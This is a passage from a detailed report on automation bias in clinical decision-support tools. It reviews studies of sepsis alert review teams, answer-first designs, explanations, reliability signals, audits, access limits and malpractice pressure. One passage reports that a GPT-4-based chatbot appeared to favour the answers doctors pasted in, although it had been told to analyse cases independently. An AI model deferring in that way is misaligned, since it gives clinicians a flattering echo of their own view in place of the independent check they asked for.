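Doctors may also be more likely to believe a reviewer's mistake than the software's. A doctor who hears about a patient from a nurse may reasonably assume that the nurse has found something worrying in the chart. Suppose that, without review, doctors act on 20% of the software's false alerts and treat 19 patients unnecessarily. Careful reviewers forward only 19 false alerts, so even doctors who believed every call would treat no more patients unnecessarily than before. Over-reliant reviewers forward 76, so unnecessary treatment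 would increase if doctors believed more than a quarter of those false calls. If they believed half, they would treat 38 patients unnecessarily, twice as many as without review.

The benefit therefore depends on how well reviewers reject false alerts, and the 80% here is an assumption. As a rough guide to practice, emergency nurses at UC San Diego said they would pass on about 55% of alerts, compared with 41% for the careful reviewers in the table and 83% for the over-reliant ones. Like an override rate, the 55% figure doesn't show whether the nurses chose well. Boussina and colleagues found that patients were more likely to receive timely antibiotics when the nurse notified the doctor, but this may be partly because nurses called about the patients who looked sickest.

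### What central review adds to oversight

When a pop-up goes to everyone treating a patient, each person can assume that somebody else has dealt with it. At Kaiser and Duke, one nurse is responsible for following up each alert. Kaiser can check the record for whether the rapid response nurse met her deadline, which it could hardly do for a banner shown to dozens of people.

Reviewers also get far more practice than ward nurses. Kaiser's threshold produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a ward nurse with five patients would see roughly one a week. Across the 19 hospitals in the study, about 34 patients a day crossed the threshold for the first time. A small team that reads all those charts could learn which kinds of patients the model tends to get wrong.

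This practice helps only if reviewers find out about the model's failures, and at Duke they seem to have heard more about its successes. Nurses told Sandhu and colleagues that they came to trust the model because patients it had flagged turned out to have sepsis, and some of the nurses later met those patients in intensive care. But one emergency doctor recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. A hospital that relies on reviewers to judge a model should therefore show them the cases the model missed as well as those it caught.

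A small group of users also makes it easier to report problems to the people who maintain the model. Duke's nurses had a two-minute feedback survey on the tablet, and a committee of nurses, doctors and administrators met every month to decide on changes. The developers remained responsible for the system after launch and released a new version of the app about two months later. The review nurses also began to call the patient's own nurse directly when it emerged that messages about treatment were passing through a charge nurse, who coordinated the department.

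Hiding the scores from the ward might also reduce omission errors there, because a nurse who never sees a low score cannot be reassured by it. But she may know that somebody is watching the patients remotely, and be reassured when nobody calls. This would be dangerous at Kaiser, where the model misses half of the patients who deteriorate. No study described here tested either possibility.

### Delay, single points of failure and rank

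A review team adds at least one person between the prediction and the treatment. Kaiser's model predicts 12 hours ahead, so a nurse who uses the full three hours still leaves nine hours. Duke's predicts only four hours ahead. Nurses at Duke sometimes waited for more information before calling because they were uncomfortable judging a patient from a nearly empty chart. They also avoided calling just before a shift change, and one said it could take an hour or two to reach a busy doctor. Central review therefore suits slow deterioration better than sepsis in an emergency department, where half of Duke's sepsis patients met the criteria within two hours of arriving.

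A small review team is also a single point of failure. If a remote nurse wrongly discards an alert, nobody on the ward knows there was one. A ward nurse who wrongly dismisses alerts about patients with chronic lung disease affects only her own patients, but a central reviewer with the same habit could affect patients in 21 hospitals. The team also depends on the software working, and Sepsis Watch was unavailable for about 29 hours of its six-month pilot (99.34% availability).

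The difference in rank between nurses and senior doctors caused friction at Duke. One doctor described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow" and even less helpful when it contained nothing new. Another complained that ordering a blood culture reliably prompted a call an hour later, although she was already considering infection when she ordered it. The nurses responded by grouping several patients into one call, asking whether it was a good time, and mentioning details from the chart to show they had read it. In *Repairing Innovation*, their study of Sepsis Watch, Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue it.

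Rank also affects which mistakes a review team can catch. One nurse said she did not argue when a doctor was unconcerned, because the doctor knew the patient and she was only looking at a screen. Such deference lets doctors reject false alerts, but it lets them reject correct ones just as easily. A hospital that wants reviewers to catch doctors' mistakes would have to let the reviewers take disagreements to someone else.

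Other doctors felt pressure to go along with the calls. One nurse said that early in the programme, some worried about being sued for malpractice if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. Doctors who did not trust a prediction still reported ordering tests sooner or watching the patient more closely. They also said that a phone call got their attention immediately, whereas they were more likely to ignore a pop-up. All of this helps when the alert is right, but when it is wrong, the same pressure could lead a doctor to treat a patient she would otherwise not have treated.

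### Whether anyone measured automation bias

None of the studies of these three systems measured how often clinicians followed a wrong alert when they would have decided correctly without it. Kaiser's researchers measured deaths, intensive care admissions and length of stay. The TREWS figures cover deaths and responses to alerts. Duke's plan came closest because it included checks for overtreatment of patients at risk of sepsis, but overtreatment can have many causes besides the software.

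The only direct comments on over-reliance come from the ethnographic work at Duke. Sendak and colleagues concluded from observation and usage data that early in the pilot "the model may have been given too much credence" and that clinicians adjusted over time, but they did not quantify this. Nurses interviewed by Sandhu and colleagues also thought that someone unfamiliar with sepsis might depend too heavily on the model. These reports are plausible and come from people who knew the system well, but the sample was 15 clinicians, four of whom had helped to develop the system.

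Some later research looks more directly at who should receive an alert. Columbia University's trial *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, now listed as completed, randomly assigned emergency patients to have their sepsis alerts sent to nurses, prescribing clinicians, or both. This design can separate the effect of the recipient from the effect of the alert, which Kaiser's could not. But the main outcome is how soon patients receive treatment, and staff who believed every alert would score well on that measure. The alert also applies a written rule and goes to treating staff, so the trial does not test a central team that reviews a learned model's predictions. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025) also studies treating staff, examining how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect physicians' compliance with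 the recommended process.

Canadian researchers evaluated CHARTwatch, a deterioration model whose risk information went to charge and bedside nurses. They compared 13,649 general medicine admissions with 8,470 admissions to other units that had no alerts, as *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes. This helps separate the programme's effect from general improvements in care, but it compares alerts with no alerts, not different recipients of alerts.

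Kaiser could use its own data to estimate more reliably whether the alerts help patients near the 8% threshold. It would compare patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should be almost equally sick. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this method, known as regression discontinuity, to a programme based on another of Epic's models.

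Measuring automation bias among the reviewers would take a separate test. A hospital could give them past charts, including charts of patients the model had wrongly flagged, and hide the model's score on a random half to compare the reviewers' judgments with and without it.

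## Safeguards at the moment of use

Safeguards at the moment of use change when advice appears, what accompanies it, or what the clinician must do before acting on it. They leave everyone's access to the tool unchanged and, unlike a hard stop, leave the final decision to the clinician. Researchers have tested whether several of these safeguards reduce automation bias, but they have rarely done the same for limits on access. A good safeguard leads clinicians to reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more correct advice, but several experiments measured only one of these effects.

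### Answering before seeing the advice

A clinician who records her own diagnosis before the software shows its answer has to examine the patient's data herself. If the two answers differ, she has a reason to look again. Psychologists call this step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick, habitual judgement.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps on 199 members of the public recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

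When the AI was wrong, people working without it chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its suggestion immediately and 27% for those with a forcing step. The forcing steps therefore recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. The three steps did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment which is best.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57% with a forcing step and 56% without. Since the AI gave wrong advice for a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that the forcing step lowered participants' accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Participants apparently rejected some good advice along with the bad. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from bad advice.

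In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. For findings on which experts usually agree, radiologists who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain.

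The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer made little use of it. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that disagreed with the AI. They may have anchored on their own answers instead of the AI's. Answering first did not take noticeably longer (both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image), but the radiologists who did so found the AI less useful.

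Newer clinical experiments give less support for the practice. In November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* on a test of an AI tool that became less accurate during use. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and finally none.

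For the last ten recordings, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice were right 52% of the time after seeing it, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The first group's initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, so these participants must have abandoned many correct answers. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

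Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, because their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a non-clinical experiment in which people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their first answer, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. Recording an answer first may therefore do little to protect an unsure clinician from automation bias, while making a confident one harder to correct. This might explain why the veterinary radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience, kept their answers, while the heart-sound participants, nearly half of whom had no professional experience, did not.

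The result for the last ten recordings needs some caution. The researchers had also paired each of these sounds with a picture from a different recording, which may have confused the two groups differently. Also, few real tools drop from 90% accuracy to zero within an hour.

Two other experiments directly compared answering before seeing the AI's output with answering after, and found no overall difference. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. Their final accuracy was similar whether they answered first or saw the AI's output first. According to the paper's summary, showing the AI's output first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The main evidence is that a larger share of participants were right only when the AI was right, and this increase was not significant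 among members of the public.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone did at least as well as the doctors, so this trial mainly shows how much accuracy doctors lose by holding on to a first answer when the advice is good.

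Answering first took about a minute longer per case, which was not a significant difference. The trial also revealed a problem specific to chatbots. Doctors in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI then seemed to favour those answers, although the researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore store the doctor's first answer where the chatbot cannot read it.

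### Advice on request and the second reader

A clinician who must click to see advice has probably thought about the case first. But Buçinca and colleagues tested this requirement only on members of the public. Wrong advice also still seems to have misled the AI-trained physicians described earlier, even though they could choose whether to use the chatbot.

Advice on request also helps only those who ask for it. The emergency doctors who had an accurate tool opened it less often as the weeks passed. The design is particularly unsuitable for sepsis, because a nurse who does not suspect sepsis has no reason to request a score.

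When software acts as a second reader, the clinician finishes her own reading before the software points out what she may have missed. Ideally, it can only add findings to hers. She has already searched the whole image, so the absence of a flag cannot discourage her from looking. This should prevent omission errors better than commission errors, since she may still believe a false flag.

Experiments have shown the benefit of alerts more clearly than the risk. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, but all the alerts they saw were correct. The paper warns that correct alerts could help junior doctors most, but wrong alerts could also mislead them most.

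Clinicians may also accept a second reader's output without looking at the image again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who rated mammograms, reassessed them with AI, and explained any change. When they changed their suspicion rating, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. A hospital could ask clinicians to mark the part of the image that changed their minds, which would be hard to do without looking at it again.

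The main drawback is the added time, because the clinician must do a complete reading before the software can help. She might also read less carefully if she expects the software to catch her mistakes, which would undo part of the benefit.

### Lists, warnings and explanations

The FDA's 2022 guidance assumed that people are more likely to rely too much on a single answer than on a list of options. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from images and short descriptions. Some worked alone, while others saw a single answer from GPT-4, its list of five possible diagnoses, or its answer with step-by-step reasoning.

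When the AI's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the AI's explanation was correct. Those who saw a single answer did so in 25% to 31% of cases. A list may look thorough and so make its first item more convincing. However, the AI was wrong about more cases when it produced a list, and radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes alone, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

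*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares clinicians' decisions with and without AI advice. In one version, the advice influenced clinicians even though the AI presented treatment plans as options to consider. They chose the good plans it named 57.2% of the time, compared with 29.7% without AI, but they also chose the poor ones 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% without AI.

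In another version, the AI named plans to avoid. Its warnings against risky plans made no significant difference to how often clinicians chose them (5.0%, against 5.2% before), because few had wanted them anyway. When it wrongly warned against a good plan, the share choosing that plan fell significantly, from 15.5% to 4.1%. This result comes from six cases, but it is a good reason to test a warning before assuming that it is the cautious choice.

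Explanations are supposed to help clinicians notice a model's faulty reasoning. If a model diagnoses pneumonia because of a mark on the edge of an X-ray, a picture highlighting that mark should expose the mistake. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested such pictures in the experiment with deliberately biased AI mentioned earlier (*JAMA*, 2023) and found that they did not undo the harm the biased AI caused.

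Written explanations look more promising in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the AI's mistakes.

This conclusion has two problems. The AI was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave only an answer, so radiologists who saw the reasoning received better advice. And when the AI was wrong, they gave its diagnosis about 30% of the time, much like radiologists who saw no reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better in an analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness. But in cases where the AI's accuracy was the same in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference.

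Xu and colleagues found that written explanations can increase over-reliance on AI among people without medical training. They asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with a written explanation and by 14.6 points with the prediction alone. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 and 8.6 points respectively. People evidently followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, whether or not the explanation was good.

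For these participants, the explanations still did more good than harm, because the AI was right about 10 of every 12 images. Explanations raised accuracy by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, explanations would lower total accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which reported the experiment's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August, described trained clinicians as much more resistant to persuasion. But the physicians' task was harder, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A doctor who would have been wrong anyway cannot lose accuracy by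 following wrong advice, so the experiment could hardly have detected much automation bias among the physicians.

The physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with a written explanation (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This could be useful if it leads an unsure doctor to ask a colleague. The explanations did not add to diagnostic accuracy, which improved by 17.7 points with them and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, a difference that was not significant.

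### Signals that a particular answer is unreliable

Software that flagged doubtful answers could spare clinicians from having to find every error themselves. The best trial of such a signal is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026. The 72 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had already trained in using language models. They assessed six written cases and could open a panel with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

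A randomly chosen group of physicians also received two cues. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and each recommendation came with a numerical rating and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration, also titled *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the light's colour depended on the average of confidence ratings for the recommendation from three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

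Reviewers graded the answers much as in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues. Physicians with the on-screen cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), a useful improvement.

The trial does not show how the cues worked. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so physicians may have rejected more of the wrong advice, made better use of the right advice, or both. Everyone in the group saw both cues, so it is unclear whether the accuracy figure contributed anything. The trial also cannot show how much automation bias remained, because no group worked without the chatbot.

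The traffic light may also work less well for a chatbot's own errors than for planted ones. Other language models can probably detect an error that a researcher has inserted into a good answer. But if all the models make the same mistake, they will approve the wrong answer, and a green light would make that answer more convincing. A hospital would have to pay for three additional ratings per recommendation. It should also check how often the light is orange, since doctors may learn to ignore a warning that almost always appears.

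The evidence on each kind of cue by itself comes from members of the public. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 US adults, recruited online, to predict whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. One group had no AI, and the rest saw AI predictions that were right 80% of the time. Some were also told this overall figure. Others saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people.

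| Information shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Unlike an overall figure, a figure for similar cases helps people decide which predictions to reject. This fits the earlier doubts about showing source attributes at the bedside, since a validation result is also an average over many patients. For a sepsis score, a similar-case signal might show that one in ten recent surgical patients with this score had sepsis.

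Both signals did harm when they were misleading. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the AI appeared reliable in half of those it got wrong. In that half, people who saw either signal were more likely to follow the AI than people who saw only its prediction. They were less likely to follow it when the signal correctly indicated that the AI might be wrong.

Participants who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases followed its overconfident errors slightly less often than those who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not significant, and both groups followed these errors more often than participants with no signal. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the finding in *Beyond Confidence Scores* when they apply these results to physicians and say that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Participants also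 learned after every prediction whether they had been right. This feedback, which clinicians rarely get, would have helped participants learn how far to trust the signal.

Software could instead hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians decided whether patients with acute respiratory failure needed antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, with AI predictions for the three conditions these drugs treat. When the AI was wrong, clinicians decided correctly 50% of the time if they saw its prediction, compared with 62% without AI. Hiding the prediction and showing a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of this loss.

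But clinicians who saw the message left more patients untreated than clinicians working without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

The experiment also tested the method under very favourable conditions. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction but only a few right ones. Software in clinical use would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would show clinicians some of its most confident errors.

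### Answering for decisions and practising with failures

Accountability might reduce automation bias by giving people a reason to check automated advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2000. People who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. A hospital could apply this by telling doctors that a colleague will discuss a few of their AI-assisted decisions with them each month.

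The effect probably depends on which decisions doctors have to justify. A doctor who must justify every override, but never an acceptance, has an incentive to follow the tool. Some doctors at Duke felt similar pressure when they worried about being sued for rejecting a sepsis warning. A fair rule would ask doctors to justify a sample of both overrides and acceptances.

Holding a clinician accountable also cannot help her notice a problem she has no means of detecting. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share responsibility for malfunctions because they can monitor many patients at once. An analyst who sees 500 alerts can tell whether the model has deteriorated, which a nurse cannot judge from two false alerts in a shift.

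Practice with a tool's failures is more specific than general AI training. A hospital could show staff several cases the tool got wrong, explain what the cases had in common, and let them practise on new ones. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested a related exercise in which members of the public looked for an AI's weaknesses. Across all conditions, participants estimated that the AI would get about 5.8 of ten tasks right, although its accuracy was 80%. Their own final accuracy was 64%, so they would have done better by accepting all the AI's advice.

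These averages include people who did not do the exercise, so the exercise may not have caused the distrust. But they show why such training should include the tool's successes in realistic proportions. If the tool is wrong in half the practice cases but only one in 50 real cases, staff may learn to reject advice they should follow. No experiment described here has tested this kind of practice on clinicians.

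### Auditing the advice that clinicians accept

Hospitals often review overrides because the software records them along with clinicians' reasons. These reviews are a poor way to find automation bias, because a clinician who makes a commission error has accepted incorrect advice, so there is no override to review.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Clinicians follow 20 of the wrong ones and override the other 30. They also override 95 of the 950 right ones. A reviewer who examines all 125 overrides will find the 95 right recommendations that clinicians rejected, but none of the 20 wrong ones they followed (commission errors). She could easily conclude that the staff trust the tool too little. The 20 errors are among the 875 accepted recommendations, and a random sample of 100 of those would contain only about two errors.

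A hospital can search more efficiently by choosing cases in which later evidence contradicted the advice, such as patients who started antibiotics after a sepsis alert and stopped within two days because tests showed no infection. This would miss errors that later evidence didn't reveal, so the hospital should also review a small random sample. To find omission errors, it needs to search separately among patients whom the tool did not flag but who were later found to have the condition.

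Audits work better if clinicians record a first answer before they see the system's advice. The hospital can then count how often the advice changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and how often it changed a wrong answer to a correct one. This may be a stronger reason to require first answers than their effect on decisions, which is uncertain. Requiring them in only a random sample of cases would be enough for an audit and would save most of the time clinicians would otherwise spend recording them.

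An audit by itself changes nothing for the patients it covers. It can reduce later errors only if the hospital uses its findings to correct the tool, adjust a threshold or give clinicians feedback.

### Which safeguards have the best evidence

The table ranks the safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they reduce errors from wrong advice. Case-specific signals come first because a randomised trial with physicians found a benefit from a design that a hospital could install. Hiding predictions comes second because the method relied on knowing the correct diagnoses, although its experiment measured the effect on wrong advice more directly.

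| Safeguard | Evidence of benefit | Effect on the use of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific reliability signals | One trial with physicians and one experiment with the public | The public followed right advice more; not separated out for physicians |
| Hiding predictions likely to be wrong | One experiment with clinicians under favourable conditions | Loses any right predictions it hides, and clinicians undertreated when it hid predictions |
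| Answering first | Clear benefit with the public, small or no benefit with clinicians, and harm in one test | Clinicians and the public seem to reject more of it |
| Accountability for accuracy | One laboratory experiment | Unknown |
| Advice on request | One experiment with the public | Lost whenever clinicians do not ask |
| Second reader | Finds missed problems, but untested with wrong alerts | Little reason to expect a loss |
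| Explanations | Mostly no protection, and harm to the public when the AI was wrong | The public followed it more; no clear change for clinicians |
| Practice with failures | Untested on clinicians | May cause excessive distrust |
| Audits | No direct test | Depends on what the hospital does with the results |

A safeguard that makes people reject more advice, right or wrong, is worthwhile only if the tool is wrong often enough. In the veterinary experiment, answering first raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when it was right. At those rates, it would raise total accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. In the experiment with meals, the gain was 19 points and the loss about five, so the AI would have to be wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

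Most hospitals would not knowingly use a diagnostic tool that bad, so requiring a first answer for every case is hard to justify by total accuracy alone. The requirement makes more sense where following wrong advice would do much more harm than ignoring right advice, for example before an irreversible operation. Sepsis alerts are wrong far more often, but a missed patient may die, while a false alarm may take only a few minutes. A hospital should therefore be wary of any safeguard that makes nurses dismiss more alerts, correct and false alike.

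## Whether limiting access reduces over-reliance: the argument step by step

Nobody appears to have tested the same tool under wide and narrow access and counted how often clinicians followed its wrong advice. A hospital that limits access to reduce over-reliance is therefore relying on an argument, which needs five premises:

1. The limit exposes fewer people to wrong advice.
2. The people who keep access over-rely on the tool less than the people who lose it.
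3. The limit adds a real check on the advice.
4. Staff do not get round the limit.
5. The benefit patients lose is smaller than the harm they avoid.

Not every limit on access depends on all five. When a hospital takes a tool away from some doctors and gives them nothing in its place, how well the remaining users judge the advice hardly matters, because they are treating other patients. Their judgement matters a great deal when they screen the advice for everyone, as Kaiser's remote nurses do.

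### Limits on activation

When the limit applies to activation, the argument fails at its first premise, because having fewer analysts does not change who receives the alerts. The second premise does not apply either, since the analysts do not act on the advice at the bedside.

A narrower argument might work. Careful activators could refuse bad models and choose better thresholds, so less of the advice reaching clinicians would be wrong. Suppose 15% of a hospital's automated advice is wrong under loose control and 10% under tight control, and wrong advice raises the chance of an error by 30 percentage points. Tight control would then reduce the added errors from 4.5 to 3 per 100 cases. This is a worthwhile reduction, but clinicians would be at least as likely as before to follow the wrong advice that remains.

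Even this benefit depends on a silent test with local patients, which the federal activation clause does not require. A committee of 20 that insists on the test will probably achieve the benefit, but two analysts who switch on whatever a department head requests will not. Keeping the group small helps mainly because a hospital would struggle to hold 400 people to the same procedure.

Testing also delays patients' access to good tools. Suppose a good tool adds 10.5 correct decisions per 100 cases, a figure explained below, and doctors would use it for 200 cases a month. A six-month delay would then mean 126 fewer correct decisions. A bad tool that was wrong half the time, but affected clinicians in the same way, would lose 7.5 correct decisions per 100 cases. That comes to 540 over three years if nobody noticed, but only 90 if staff noticed within six months. If a committee caught every bad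 tool and nobody would otherwise have noticed the problem for three years, its delay would be justified if about one tool in five were bad. If staff would have noticed within six months, more than half would have to be bad. A hospital that watches its tools closely after launch can therefore test them for less time beforehand.

Tight control can also leave a bad tool running, because few people have permission to switch it off. A hospital could let more people pause a tool than activate one. For example, a charge nurse might suspend an alert that was firing for every patient, and an analyst would have to approve turning it back on.

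### Fewer people, but as much wrong advice

Limiting who receives a tool's output reduces the number of people who see wrong advice, but it may not reduce the number of wrong decisions, which are what harm patients. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 100 are wrong, and 400 nurses receive them. If the hospital sends them all to only ten of those nurses, the other 390 no longer see any wrong advice, but the ten still receive all 100 wrong recommendations between them. If nurses follow 30% of wrong advice under either arrangement, they make 30 wrong decisions a month in both cases.

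The hospital would certainly reduce exposure to the tool's wrong advice if it stopped using the tool for some patients, but those patients would also lose its correct advice. If the hospital keeps using the tool for every patient, errors will fall only if the ten reviewers judge the advice better than the 400 nurses did. Experience with the specific task seems to partly protect specialists who read images from automation bias, but no trial has isolated the effect of training. The reviewers' greater practice with the tool could also help if the hospital tells them about the tool's mistakes.

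### Malpractice and the pressure to agree

A reviewer who knows the tool well may still hesitate to reject its advice if she fears a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November on experiments suggesting that this fear is reasonable.

In the main experiment, published in NEJM AI in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 members of the public with two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Some participants read nothing about AI, while others learned whether an AI system had found the problem. Some also learned how often the system made mistakes. The table gives the brain bleed results, taken from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025)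 and Bettelheim's report.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

A radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found fared about 17 points worse than one who missed it without AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

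In both lawsuits the radiologist was wrong, and the experiment did not include a radiologist who followed a false flag. It therefore shows that people blame a doctor more for rejecting correct advice, which is not quite over-reliance. But a radiologist has to decide before she knows whether the flag is correct. She may face a jury if she rejects a true flag, whereas a patient who has an unnecessary scan because she accepted a false one will probably not sue. Bernstein fears that doctors will order more scans and examinations to protect themselves, which would mean more commission errors.

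This pressure also exists in countries without juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, compared US adults with German adults and German physicians, 2,808 people in all. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

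When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave the doctor an average rating of 5.45 for accepting it and 4.74 for rejecting it. German physicians were more lenient, but the gap was similar (6.03 and 5.31). When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, every group rated accepting and rejecting it about the same.

A different recommendation from the AI was enough to make the standard dose look less reasonable to Americans. They rated a doctor who gave that dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it, but 5.03 if the AI had recommended something else. Among German physicians the gap was smaller and not statistically significant.

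These are judgements of a single invented case, so they are a rough guide to real verdicts. If they hold more widely, the legal pressure to accept wrong advice is strongest when that advice is also conventional. For example, software might recommend the usual dose for a patient whose kidneys cannot clear the drug. A doctor who rejected that advice would depart from both the software and common practice, and would have to explain both departures if the patient did badly.

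Limiting access does not remove this pressure, because somebody still has to accept or reject the advice. If five specialists handle all of a hospital's AI flags, each will reject more flags than each of the 50 doctors who shared the work before. Any rejection could end in court, so the specialists may have more reason than their colleagues to accept the advice to avoid legal risk. Doctors who lose access no longer have to reject flags, but they may face a different claim. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) explains that courts could find a doctor negligent for not using AI, or for ignoring it, if its use becomes part of standard care.

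A hospital can reduce the pressure without changing who has access. In Bernstein's experiment, participants who learned the AI's error rate were more sympathetic to radiologists, so a hospital should keep a record of how often its tool is wrong on local patients. Bettelheim also reports a later finding by Bernstein and colleagues that double-checking AI results could lower doctors' legal risk, although doctors may not have time for this.

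The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to change the law instead. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). In November it called for laws to protect physicians when AI products they used as intended injure patients. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require a particular product. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) contrasts this with a wrongful death case in Alabama, in which the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors.

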